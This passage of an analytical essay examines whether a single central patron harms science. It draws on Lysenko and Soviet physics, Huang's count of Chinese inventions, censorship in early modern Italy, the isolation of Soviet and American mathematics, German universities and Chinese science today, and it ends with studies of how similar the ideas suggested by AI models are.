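Soviet geneticists regained some influence after the war. The Academy of Sciences planned a new genetics institute outside Lysenko's control, and biologists from many fields complained to the party about him. In October 1947 Lysenko asked Stalin for help. He was trying to breed a branching wheat from 200 grams of seed that Stalin had given him, and later promised yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. Stalin replied four days later that Ivan Michurin's approach to biology was the only scientific one. Michurin was a dead fruit breeder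 whose name Lysenko had borrowed for his own ideas. A free press could have reminded readers that earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed, which Lysenko knew.

Soviet genetics suffered its final defeat at a meeting of the agricultural academy from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Stalin edited Lysenko's opening speech, which attacked genetics as reactionary. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. On the last day, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight immediately recanted. Joseph Rapoport, the only one of the eight who never recanted, did not return to science for ten years.

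That autumn the universities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or were demoted. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. A second funder would have mattered most at this point, because dismissed geneticists could have gone on working elsewhere, kept their strains alive and trained students. Some did continue a little of this work by disguising it. Pavel Lukyanenko had used genetics to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust disease, but he told the meeting that he had followed Lysenko's approach.

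In the 1950s, physicists became something like a second funder for genetics, with enough money and prestige to shelter a subject that the biology establishment still rejected. In 1955, more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's dominance. They included the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could not easily ignore. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy. In 1956 and 1957, physics institutes set up genetics laboratories, and the Academy of Sciences opened a genetics institute in Siberia.

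But Khrushchev kept Lysenko as his adviser on agriculture. Genetics returned fully to teaching and research only after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964. Lysenko's followers continued to run many agricultural schools, and the man who had chaired the 1948 meeting led the agricultural academy until 1978.

### Five official successes

Kojevnikov points out in *Games of Stalinist Democracy* that party leaders counted Lysenko's victory as one of five successes they had achieved by bringing ideological debate into scholarship. The results of the five had little in common, although many accounts treat Lysenko's victory as typical of Soviet science.

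| Field | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy, 1947 | Philosophers criticised a textbook by the party's head of propaganda | He lost his party post and became director of the Institute of Philosophy; the field gained a journal |
| Biology, 1948 | The party endorsed Lysenko | A ban on genetics |
| Linguistics, 1950 | Stalin rejected the official theory of language | A return to the internationally accepted approach |
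| Physiology, 1950 | Ivan Pavlov's former pupils fought over his legacy and his institutes | One monopoly replaced another |
| Political economy, 1951 | Economists and officials discussed a new textbook in private | No apparent decision, but Stalin wrote a book |

These debates were meant to help a one-party country discover its faults. Party theorists argued that a capitalist democracy improves because parties compete, and that a country with one party needs a substitute. Theirs was organised criticism. On special occasions, subordinates could attack a powerful official, who had to confess his mistakes. Stalin had written in 1930 that stagnation would be inevitable without self-criticism, and in 1948 officials encouraged scholars to adopt the method.

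The Soviet leadership understood that it lacked rivals and tried to manufacture dissent. This failed partly because participants could disagree only until a congress or a referee announced the answer. Anyone who continued to disagree after that counted as disloyal. A scientist whose idea loses a debate at one university can usually keep working on it at another, but Soviet geneticists had no such option after August 1948.

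This procedure could also correct an error, as it did in linguistics. From about 1930, the official theory was Nikolai Marr's, which held that languages began as many and were merging towards one, rather than descending from a few common ancestors. His followers presented the theory as Marxist. They tolerated some disagreement in practice until 1948, when radicals began a campaign modelled on the one in biology. By late 1949 the radicals had silenced most of their opponents in Moscow and Leningrad.

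The main exception was Arnold Chikobava in Georgia, where the local party leaders, the Georgian academy and the university in Tbilisi all supported him. In April 1950 those party leaders went to present Stalin with a new Georgian dictionary and took along its editor, Chikobava. Stalin asked him to write down his objections to Marr. *Pravda*, the party's main newspaper, published them in May and followed them with weeks of argument on both sides. In June, Stalin wrote his own article rejecting Marr's theory.

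Kojevnikov judges Stalin's linguistics trivial but surprisingly competent. It restored the ordinary comparative study of languages, but linguists could not openly use the newer structuralist approach, which analyses a language as a system of related parts, for several more years. The correction depended on a local patron who had protected a dissenter for years, and on a chance to meet Stalin. If the Georgian leaders had conformed a year earlier, Stalin might never have heard the argument.

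Chance mattered because thousands of people wrote to Stalin, and nobody could predict which letters would reach him or move him. Once he took an interest in a dispute, his verdict bound the whole country. Holloway notes that Stalin seemed to recognise the difficulty. In the linguistics debate he wrote that no science can flourish without "a battle of opinions". But he also claimed that the party could have its own position on scientific questions, and he had no reliable way of knowing whether that position was right.

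### Why physics did better

Physicists nearly had a meeting like Lysenko's. In the winter of 1948–49, a committee prepared a national conference at which physicists from Moscow University hoped to humble their more privileged colleagues in the Academy. A draft resolution called for a struggle against grovelling before the West. The party leadership cancelled the conference shortly before it was due to begin in March 1949.

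The usual explanation is that leading physicists warned Beria that the conference would delay the atomic bomb, and that Stalin wanted the bomb more than correct philosophy. Holloway finds this plausible but says no document proves it. Kojevnikov thinks the archives suggest that a party official, Dmitry Shepilov, and possibly Sergei Vavilov quietly persuaded the party secretariat that the organisers were badly prepared. Both explanations could be partly true. Nuclear scientists did write to Beria in 1952 to complain about an attack on quantum mechanics.

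The bomb project also had a test that was hard to fake, because a bomb that did not explode would have been obvious to everyone involved. By contrast, officials monitored the effects of Lysenko's methods very poorly, and he could always blame a bad harvest on the weather or on saboteurs.

Kapitsa wanted the project to have a single plan and a single commander. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific leader, instead had his teams develop two types of reactor and every possible method of separating uranium isotopes at the same time, and the managers gave similar tasks to two groups to compare their results. Kozhevnikov suggests that Beria may have wanted this mainly to keep the scientists dependent on him. Whatever the motive, a central patron had deliberately created competition, though Kapitsa considered the expense wasteful.

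Central planning was good at concentrating effort on such a goal. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, yet in 1951 its atomic project employed more than 600,000 people, about a third of them at uranium deposits in Germany. Espionage and captured German specialists helped, but the achievement was still considerable. The rocket programme put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961.

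Soviet scientists also did well at research that nobody had ordered. In the early 1930s, Pavel Cherenkov, a student in Sergei Vavilov's laboratory, noticed a faint glow that he and Vavilov could not explain as ordinary fluorescence. Igor Tamm and Ilya Frank, two physicists at the same institute, explained it in 1937 as the light that a particle gives off when it travels through a material faster than light does. Cherenkov, Tamm and Frank shared a Nobel Prize in 1958. Andrei Kolmogorov set out the modern foundations of probability theory in 1933.

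Graham's explanation is that the system worked fairly well where the elite scientists in charge were talented, as they often were in theoretical physics and mathematics, and badly where they were second-rate, as in biology for much of the period. Theoretical work is also cheap. A mathematician needs little from a patron beyond a salary, and colleagues can check a proof without asking a ministry for land or a factory.

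Soviet mathematicians and physicists also faced repression, however. In 1936 *Pravda* attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin for publishing abroad, and he lost most of his influence. The police arrested physicists as well as biologists. Both fields succeeded despite a good deal of repression, so it is harder to explain their success by saying that the state left them alone.

A weakness of the priority programmes was that the government mostly used them to catch up with the West. Holloway reports that officials tended not to support an original idea until scientists could show that someone in the West was doing similar work. In the 1960s and 1970s the leadership turned down plans for nationwide computer networks, and their designers had nobody else to ask. The Soviet Union built the largest research community in the world, but it never overtook the West in technology, even in weapons.

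### What the historians disagree about

Historians explain this mixed record in different ways. Nikolai Krementsov, in *Stalinist Science* (1997), interprets the postwar campaign as the party's attempt to gain complete control over scientists. Kojevnikov replies that this interpretation generalises from biology. In his view, officials seldom had scientific aims of their own. They supplied rules for debate, and scholars used the debates to pursue old quarrels, competing to put them in political language that might convince a referee.

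The five debates support Kojevnikov, since a plan to impose one doctrine should have produced more consistent results. The party's changing view of biology also supports him, since Marxism can hardly have dictated all three of the positions it took. Around 1930, Soviet Marxists condemned Lamarckism, the belief that organisms inherit characteristics their parents acquired. Kojevnikov's *Toward a Post-Cold War Historiography* recounts that they had made a version of it official by 1948 and accepted molecular biology after 1964.

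But he may overstate how open the outcome was in biology. In October 1947, nine months before the meeting that was supposed to settle the question, Stalin privately told Lysenko that only Michurin's approach was scientific. Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that Lysenko was certain to win. Geneticists believed they were taking part in a debate, and most participants did not know that Stalin had already decided it.

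David Joravsky, who wrote one of the first major studies of Lysenko, had a different objection. He thought Kojevnikov's focus on rituals neglected the moral differences between the people involved, and that Stalin's intervention in linguistics marked a real retreat from party control of science. Kojevnikov answered that the debate of 1950 followed the same rules as that of 1948 and only had a better result. The physiology meeting that summer left its field with another monopoly, which suggests that Kojevnikov is right about this.

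The dispute affects how much good intentions would help. If the harm came from a desire for control, a ruler without that desire would avoid it. Kojevnikov instead blames a strong belief, which well-meaning people can share, that every question has one true answer and that society should settle on it without delay.

Graham asked more broadly whether science needs political freedom or money more. He concluded that the Soviet Union repressed science atrociously but financed it more generously, relative to its resources, than any other country in history. According to MIT Technology Review's *Peering In at Soviet Science*, he wrote that, judged by results, "the support counted for more than the repression".

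Events after 1991 are consistent with his view. Russian scientists gained freedom, but the state's science budget fell roughly tenfold by 1999. Thousands of the best researchers emigrated, and by 2003 Russian science was less than half its Soviet size. The collapse also showed the danger of having one funder. When the state ran out of money, all of Russian science was in trouble at once, and much of the rescue came from abroad. The financier George Soros alone gave more than $130 million between 1993 and 1996.

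Still, Graham's comparison works better for science as a whole than for any one field. Genetics did not lack money in 1948. The state was still funding an Institute of Genetics, but Lysenko ran it, so extra money for the institute would have produced more work on a false theory. A field seems to need enough freedom for its competent people to do the work, and beyond that point more money may well matter more than more freedom.

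### Average, spread and time to correct

The Soviet record is least informative about whether a single patron lowers the average level of scientific work. Kojevnikov ranks Soviet science close to the top internationally for most of the twentieth century, and Joravsky noticed that its greatest achievements roughly coincided with Stalin's rule. The state had also funded the rise of Soviet genetics before ruining it. But nobody knows what the same scientists would have done with the same money from several independent funders. The Soviet Union's isolation from foreign science further complicates the comparison, and researchers have tried to measure its effects separately.

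The wide variation in quality between fields is easier to see. It arose partly because the country's single patron usually gave each field to one person or school, so the quality of a whole discipline depended on that choice. Physics could have a gifted leader while biology had Lysenko. This resembles Sah and Stiglitz's finding that centralised appointments make the quality of managers vary more over time, except that here it varied between subjects. Having several leaders in each field would have limited the damage to biology, but it might also have made the effort in physics less concentrated.

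The spread gave some protection because scientists in strong fields could help those in weak ones. Physicists sheltered geneticists, and mathematicians from the atomic project helped rehabilitate cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, a few years after officials had called it a pseudoscience. If one system judged every field by the same standards, it might avoid appointing a Lysenko, but a mistake in those standards might damage every field and leave none able to help the others.

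The clearest effect was that errors lasted longer. Marr's theory remained official for about twenty years. Vernalisation had visibly failed by 1935, but Lysenko kept government support until 1964. Competing institutions can also be slow to correct errors. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists did not accept the idea until the 1960s. But his supporters in several countries could keep collecting evidence, because no government had ordered them to stop. Lamarckism also remained strong in France and Germany, but biologists there could study genetics whether or not their colleagues approved.

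Soviet biology relied heavily on the outside world to correct its course. Western farmers were getting better results than Soviet ones, and the discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953 made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to non-biologists. Soviet geneticists could return to a science that others had kept going without them. If Lysenko had controlled biology everywhere, there would have been no better harvests abroad for comparison, and the people who discovered the double helix might have had to leave the field.

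## Counting inventions, books and papers under central control

Anyone who doubts the lesson of Soviet genetics can cite Soviet physics as a counterexample. To get beyond single cases, economists and sociologists have counted inventions, books, papers and discoveries across whole countries. The most ambitious count covers more than two thousand years of Chinese technology. Others cover much shorter periods but separate causes better.

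### Ten thousand Chinese inventions

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, wanted to know why China, once far ahead of Europe in technology, fell behind. He and several Chinese colleagues built a database from the 27 volumes on Chinese science compiled by the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham and his collaborators, and from a history by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Digitising Needham's volumes took six years and about 40 research assistants, Huang said in ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*. The database has 10,350 entries, dating from the fifth century BCE to the nineteenth century CE, according to *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), Jesus College, Cambridge's summary of a lecture he gave there. Each entry counts equally, whatever its impact.

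Huang compares dynasties by their number of inventions per million people, as Lawfare's *A Civilization of Exams* describes. SCCEI's *Lessons of History*, a Stanford research centre's account of another lecture, sets out the three eras he finds. Inventiveness was high from the fourth century BCE to the sixth century CE, lower until the thirteenth century, and lower still until the twentieth. It peaked between about 220 and 580, after the Han dynasty collapsed and before the Sui dynasty reunited the country. Huang calls these centuries China's "European moment" because rival kingdoms fought each other, nobles were powerful, and talented people could move around.

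Most historians place the decline about a thousand years later. Needham put it in the sixteenth or seventeenth century. In The China Project's 2023 interview *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, Huang argues that Needham drew his graph from judgement instead of data, and that he was really dating the rise of European science.

Huang links the decline to empire and to ideological conformity. Empire is the less convincing explanation, because by his own dates the first and most inventive era includes the Qin and Han dynasties, which governed a mostly united China for more than four centuries. He also reports that a substantial share of inventors were on the government payroll, so state support did not in itself prevent invention. This agrees with the history of the Bureau of Astronomy, where closing the field to outsiders seemed to do more harm than political unity did.

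### How fair examinations could remove rivals

Huang mostly blames the civil service examinations, or *keju*, which the Sui rulers introduced in the late sixth century. Candidates had to memorise Confucian classics totalling 300,000 to 400,000 characters. In the mature system, clerks recopied every paper so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. By the Ming dynasty, millions of men started at the lowest level in each round and only 300 to 400 reached the last stage.

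Huang and the economist Clair Yang found no effect of family background on candidates' results in the examinations' first two rounds, which were anonymous. In the final round, the emperor presided and knew who the candidates were, and those from wealthy families did worse. Huang argues that emperors did not want senior officials who had money and connections of their own.

Huang argued on the podcast Manifold that China's examination system eventually wiped out the aristocracy and left the emperor without competitors. An ambitious man in Europe could rise through the church, commerce or a noble household, any of which might also support a scholar. In China the examinations drew ambitious men towards one career, and they all studied the same books to prepare for it. Huang thinks the years of preparation left them little time or inclination to invent anything.

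This part of his argument matters most for a benevolent order because it does not depend on a cruel or self-serving examiner. Even if examiners mark honestly, a society in which millions of able people study for the same test will probably have a narrower range of ideas than one with several tests, and the people who pass will tend to share the same blind spots. The system also did much good. Huang credits it with making coups rarer and spreading literacy, even among women, who could not sit the examinations but taught their sons.

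The link to invention is much harder to establish than the one to politics. The Sui reunited China and introduced the examinations within a few years, so the effects of the two cannot be separated by date. The examinations also started small. Huang himself credits Empress Wu, about a century later, with opening them to more people, and the founder of the Ming dynasty, in the fourteenth century, with paying for a nationwide system of preparatory schools. The examinations therefore had their greatest influence long after his score began to fall.

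China split into competing states again between 907 and 960, which provides a partial test of whether political rivalry encourages invention. Huang found no burst of inventions in that period. He suggests that it was too short, or that conformity had already taken hold. If conformity is the reason, rivalry helps only while people still have different ideas.

Kaiser Kuo, who interviewed Huang for The China Project, raised the possibility that the divided centuries were inventive because they were violent. Huang agrees that war creates demand for weapons but says demand does not supply the ideas. His team plans to separate military inventions from civilian ones. If civilian inventions also peaked between 220 and 580, war would be a weaker explanation.

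In a review for the Taipei Times (2024), the Oxford economic historian Debin Ma rejects Huang's claim that the examinations decayed under the Qing, China's last dynasty. He says that the Qing rulers perfected them as a means of control. This correction may help Huang's theory, since it places the strictest examinations in a period of low inventiveness.

### Problems with the count

Dividing the number of inventions by population can make a productive society look unproductive. Suppose 40 million people produce 100 inventions in one century, and 100 million people produce 200 in another. Inventions per million people fall from 2.5 to 2, even though output doubled. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so the total is the better measure of how fast a society's knowledge grows. The rate per million measures how inventive the average person was. Northern Song officials registered 6.2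 million households in 980 and 17.5 million in 1101, so the number of inventions would have had to nearly triple to keep that rate from falling.

The population figures are also least reliable for the period that matters most to Huang's result, 220 to 580. During war and division, officials counted fewer people, partly because many had died and partly because others had escaped the tax registers. If the estimates don't fully correct for those who escaped, they make the period look more inventive than it was.

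Equal weighting is a problem because a new kind of hinge counts as much as printing in the database. Huang answers that his team has since developed a measure of importance, and that the same period still comes first when major inventions count for more. He mentions advances in pure mathematics as examples of what people overlook. He also cites a separate study of how often later Chinese writers referred to texts from each era, in which the same centuries score highest. But older texts have had more time to attract references.

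More writing survives from later centuries, which should make later dynasties look more inventive. This bias works against Huang's finding, so it makes the finding more impressive. But histories of invention tend to record an original invention, such as the wheelbarrow, and leave out later improvements to it, which favours early periods. Huang also relies on Needham to decide what counts as an invention, and told Kuo that he had no independent ability to second-guess Needham. Ma calls the database "an amalgam of disparate inventions, varying definitions and indeterminate categories".

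Huang and four co-authors are writing a separate book on the data. In *Reframing the Needham Question*, the notice for a talk about it, Huang (2024) qualified the findings with "if valid".

### The Song dynasty

The Song dynasty (960–1279) is the most awkward case for Huang. Movable-type printing and the large-scale use of gunpowder and the compass date from this period. Needham, whose volumes supplied much of Huang's data, wrote that whenever he traced a piece of Chinese science or technology, the Song was the major focal point. Dong and Cheng (2024), in *Neo-Confucianism and the rise of science and technology in Medieval China*, quote this remark and cite an earlier count by Jin and colleagues, in which science and technology advanced significantly faster under the Northern Song than under other dynasties. They present the Song as a direct objection to Mokyr's argument that unity held China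 back.

Huang concedes that the Song dynasty challenges his thesis. He replies that it still ranks second to the divided centuries even when major inventions are given extra weight, and that it was already moving towards a single ideology. China was also not fully united under the Song, which shared the region with powerful northern neighbours and ruled only the south after 1127.

Economic estimates favour the Song too. *Two Millennia of Chinese Economic Growth* (2025) estimates that income per person, in 1990 prices, rose from 380 dollars in 220 BCE to a peak of 1,430 around 1000, then fell to about 550 by the early twentieth century. The peak lies in the middle of what Huang calls the first decline. Both the income estimates and Huang's account could be right, because income depends on the total stock of inventions in use, which can keep growing while new inventions become rarer. *Innovation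 and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) estimates that productivity grew under the Northern Song and mostly fell under the Ming and Qing. Its figures begin around 1000, so they cannot be used to test Huang's earlier peak, and productivity reflects trade and the supply of farmland as well as technology.

Historians of science do not agree on a single peak either. In *中国科学传统及其世界意义*, a survey of China's scientific tradition, Dong Guangbi (2015) names three peaks. One falls within Huang's divided centuries, one in the Northern Song, and one in the late Ming, when the examinations were in full force. He attributes the later setbacks largely to conquest and war.

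The counts therefore support a decline after the Song more strongly than a peak before the Sui. Huang and his critics nearly agree on what changed after the Song.

Neo-Confucianism was a philosophical movement that arose under the Song, and historians often blame it for turning scholars away from studying nature. Dong and Cheng found that prefectures whose scholars put more emphasis on broad learning, scepticism and the search for underlying principles also produced more scientific and technical works. To check whether the philosophy was the cause, they used differences in its popularity that they traced to wars between 859 and 959. This works only if the wars had no other lasting effect on science, which is hard to be sure of because skilled people may have fled the fighting and taught their skills elsewhere.

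In their account, the ideas spread through Confucian academies. But the movement, which had encouraged scholars to ask questions, lost its vigour after it became the state ideology, and by the Ming, scholars were mostly interpreting the classics to pass examinations. Huang similarly writes that the Mongol rulers of the Yuan dynasty put the most restrictive form of Neo-Confucianism into the curriculum and that their successors kept it.

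### Censors in Italy

Studies of shorter periods can examine one kind of interference at a time. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023), the economists Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix studied members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and recorded whose books the Church had banned. When censorship began, the banned authors had stronger publication records than the others. The gap then narrowed, and the Church banned a smaller share of authors.

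Blasutto and de la Croix attribute the falling number of Church bans to the choices of younger scholars rather than to growing tolerance. In their model, a scholar can work on ideas the Church accepts or on ideas it may ban, and learns from whatever books are available. Censorship removes some of the best books, so the next generation learns less. It also makes risky subjects less attractive, so talented people choose safe ones and the Church eventually has less to ban.

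They estimate that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher. Using logarithms keeps a few very prolific authors from dominating the average. About half of the loss came from talented people moving into safer subjects. Italy's wider troubles in these centuries had an effect about a quarter as large.

These numbers come from a model, because there was no uncensored Italy for comparison. Their accuracy depends on how well the model describes scholars' choices, and on whether publications fairly measure quality when censors were destroying some of them. But counting only bans would miss the second half of the loss. A funder's refusals could cause the same kind of loss if students notice which subjects lead to jobs.

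### Closed borders

Communist governments limited which foreign books people could read. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin, 2014) used records of about 800,000 translations to measure what changed when communism collapsed in Eastern Europe. Translations from Western languages into the languages of formerly communist countries increased about fivefold and soon approached Western European levels, while translations between the formerly communist countries' own languages fell by two thirds. These changes suggest that readers had wanted different books from the ones their governments chose.

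The study measures how ideas travel, not what people do with them. It counts a translated thriller as much as a translated chemistry textbook, and it misses the foreign research that many scientists read in the original language. The end of communism also changed prices, incomes and publishing companies, so not all of the increase came from lifting restrictions.

The First World War provides evidence on discovery itself because it cut scientists on each side off from the other side's journals and conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian colleagues until the mid-1920s. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists in fields that had relied on the best foreign research with scientists in fields that had relied on the best domestic research. Both groups lived through the war,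 so a difference between them is more likely to reflect the loss of foreign research than other effects of the war.

After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less of the research that later earned Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. Productivity fell twice as much for scientists who relied on the top 1% of foreign research as for those who relied on the top 3%, so most of the damage came from losing a small number of excellent papers.

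The comparison would mislead if the war had disrupted the first group's fields more for other reasons. Armies wanted chemists more than botanists, for example. The comparison also covers only a decade or two, when scientists who had trained for a world with open borders lost access to half of it. Over a longer period, people cut off from others may develop ideas of their own.

### What isolation preserved

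Soviet and American mathematics had about seventy years to grow apart. The Soviet authorities opened mathematicians' letters from abroad and required them to get permission to publish in other countries. After the *Pravda* campaign against Nikolai Luzin in 1936, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Soviet journals. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) compare Soviet and American mathematics to dialects of a language whose speakers have long lived apart.

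Before 1990, Americans published about three times as many mathematical papers as Soviet authors did. But on integral equations, Soviet authors published 140 papers for every 100 American ones, about four times the ratio for mathematics as a whole. In statistics, they published only 6 for every 100. One mathematician who had known Soviet colleagues since the 1960s thought they avoided statistics because it meant handling politically sensitive data.

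Much of the rest depended on who had founded a school. Andrei Kolmogorov attracted gifted students, including Vladimir Arnold, to Moscow for four decades, and Soviet work on the mathematics of motion flourished. John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard founded an equally strong American school in the study of shapes called manifolds, and neither country reproduced the other's success.

When the borders opened, Soviet and American mathematicians each knew things the other side didn't. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, was able to help because Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. The share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. For papers written before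 communism fell, the share rose to 40% above its earlier trend, although many had been available in translation for years.

In Zollman's models, scientists who communicate less take longer to all abandon the same idea, which suggests why this could happen. But the isolation also wasted work. In 1962, NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and an English translation of the report had appeared in 1960.

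Borjas and Doran found that after more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States, Americans who worked on similar subjects published less and produced fewer outstanding papers. Some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The immigrants' papers roughly made up for the loss, so total American output hardly changed.

This result reflects the limited number of university posts and journal pages as much as the number of ideas. If a journal replaces an ordinary paper with a brilliant one, the count stays the same. The study is convincing evidence of competition for jobs but weaker evidence of how much mathematics gained, and Diaconis's problem would barely show up in it.

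Isolation can therefore harm scientists by cutting them off from work they were using, as it did after 1914, but it can also preserve a different approach that proves useful generations later. That benefit depends on other countries having made different choices, as the recovery of Soviet genetics did.

### German and French medicine

Rival centres can also exist within one open community. The sociologist Joseph Ben-David (1960) studied such a case in *Scientific Productivity and Academic Organization in Nineteenth Century Medicine*, using historians' lists of medical discoveries to compare countries over time. France led at the start of the nineteenth century. Germany overtook it around mid-century and stayed ahead until well into the second half, and the United States rose later.

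Ben-David attributed the change to how the countries organised their universities rather than to better ideas, since French and German doctors read each other's work and knew the same theories. France concentrated academic medicine in Paris under a central administration, so French physiologists had far fewer employers to bargain with. The German states each had their own universities, which competed for professors. If one university refused a physiologist a laboratory or a separate chair, another might offer it to attract him, and the first then had to match the offer or lose him. In the middle decades of the century, physiology became a separate subject across the German universities.

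This comes closer than the censorship studies to testing whether the number of patrons matters. The rivals were state universities under government ministries, and the individual states continued to run them after Germany united in 1871. A single country can apparently preserve competition among its research institutions, even public ones, if it lets them keep separate budgets and appoint their own people.

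But Ben-David had only a few countries to compare, and historians' lists reflect what later doctors found important. The German states also created more posts and laboratories, so it is hard to separate the effect of competition from the effect of money. He would have replied that competition made the states spend the money. This is plausible, but a generous central government could also pay for laboratories.

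### China today

China now has such a government, and its results are the strongest modern argument against the idea that one-party rule slows science. The Nature Index covers papers in selected leading natural-science and health journals, and divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and countries. In its 2025 rankings, which cover papers from 2024, China scored 32,122 and the United States 22,083. China's score rose about 17% in a year, while the American score fell about 10%. Eight of the ten highest-ranked institutions were Chinese.

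China has the highest total score, but the American score per million people is nearly three times as high, so Huang's per-person measure of dynasties would still rank the United States first. The total matters more for the growth of knowledge, however, and China leads the world in it under a ruling party that tolerates no political rival.

Huang accepts that the Chinese state's money and organisation contributed, but he thinks the country also benefited from freedom abroad. China began sending students to the United States before the two countries restored diplomatic relations, and it signed scientific agreements with France before it had a law on joint ventures with foreign companies. A scientist from Beijing who worked at MIT had academic freedom there as well as training. Chinese technology companies similarly relied on Hong Kong's courts and financial markets. On this account, China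 always had rival centres, many of them in other countries.

China also had competition at home. The Soviet economy gave each task to one specialised organisation, while Chinese reformers let provinces and companies duplicate each other's work and compete, though the party kept control of politics. Huang considers this a major reason why China's economy did so much better than the Soviet one. A Chinese researcher may be able to turn from one university or province to another, or to a private company, which a Soviet geneticist in 1948 could not do.

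Huang dates the end of this arrangement to 2018, when Xi Jinping abolished presidential term limits. In 2023 Huang predicted that China could not keep up its rate of success on government support alone. The Nature Index figures for 2024 show no sign of a slowdown. When Kuo suggested that China might already have built up enough strength to continue for some time, Huang replied that this would not work in fields such as semiconductors, where companies in many countries depend on each other. Training a scientist takes a decade or more, so a few good years after 2018 cannot prove Huang wrong, but each further year of growth makes his prediction less plausible.

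Paper counts may also miss the weakness Huang has in mind. He believes that "Rebels create, conformists replicate", and a country that is very good at extending other people's breakthroughs could publish more papers than the country that made those breakthroughs. We would need studies of individual discoveries to tell whether this describes China, and assuming it does is risky because China's leading laboratories are improving rapidly.

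Chinese science has not gone through a break like the one in 1914, so nobody knows how it would do alone. Its researchers still read the world's journals. Most of the journals that Nature Index tracks have their editors outside China, so foreigners have approved much of the work behind China's score. Without those editors and readers, Chinese scientists would still have their laboratories but would lose some of the people best able to point out their errors.

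Control also varies by subject. Physicists and chemists can do most of their work without contradicting the party, but historians cannot. Ma writes that the current leadership uses history to legitimise its return to greater state control. China can therefore succeed in chemistry while seriously damaging the study of its own past.

Present-day China comes closest to a test of central rule itself, because it combines a single ruling party with large budgets, open scientific journals and competition between institutions. The other cases involved more specific changes. Italian scholars faced a list of banned books, and scientists in 1914 lost their foreign colleagues. In late imperial China, the examinations, the official philosophy and the empire all grew stronger together, so a count of inventions cannot separate their effects. These studies provide good evidence that censorship and isolation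 reduce discovery, and weaker evidence that closing off careers does. They do not show that a central authority would reduce discovery if it left people free to read, publish and apply for money elsewhere.

They also don't include a ruler who fits the definition of benevolence. The Catholic censors may come nearest, since many of them believed that reading a heretical book could keep a person from salvation. But the bans also protected the Church's authority, and we can't separate the two motives using only a record of which books it prohibited.

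## Tests of AI as a source and judge of research ideas

Researchers can have an AI system judge the same book fifty times, which they can't do with a sixteenth-century censor. They can also put one question to dozens of systems and compare the answers. An AI-run order would probably use AI both to suggest research and to choose among people's proposals. Its science could narrow if these systems kept suggesting the same few ideas or rejecting the same unusual ones.

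### How alike different systems' answers are

Early experiments studied people who used AI for ideas. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that AI made individual writers' work more creative but the group's work less varied. Later studies have compared the AI systems themselves.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 requests that people had made to a chatbot, none of which had a single right answer. Each model answered each request 50 times, on settings that let its answers vary. The paper reports on 25 of the models in detail.

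The researchers measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Two texts score 1 if their lists match and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

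Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause, because developers keep much of how they train their models secret. They suspect that the models were trained on some of the same data or on text generated by other models. Either would produce correlated errors, so a government that consulted several companies' models would get fewer independent answers than the number of models it consulted.

The size of the reduction is in dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores only with those of answers to unrelated requests, which average about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, so they will score far above 0.11 even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took answers from 43 of the original models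 and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. One answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 20–32% |
| To the same request, all pairs | About 61% |

On this fairer comparison, the models still repeat themselves, but much less than the original figures implied. Their answers also differ somewhat from model to model. When Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to a request and took the 50 most alike, those 50 came from about eight models. That is closer to the one model expected if every model had its own distinct answers than to the roughly 22 expected if it made no difference which model wrote an answer.

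Neither study compares the models' answers with human ones. In the original data, 90% of the models' answers mentioned a river when the task was to write a metaphor involving time. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a hundred human writers might do so nearly as often. It is becoming difficult to find out what people would think of without AI. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, then discarded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

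Metaphors and mottos are also very different from hypotheses. Two chemists may give the same answer because the evidence supports it, and nobody would want an AI to suggest a worse experiment for the sake of variety. To know whether sameness does harm, we need to know which ideas are missing.

### Which ideas go missing

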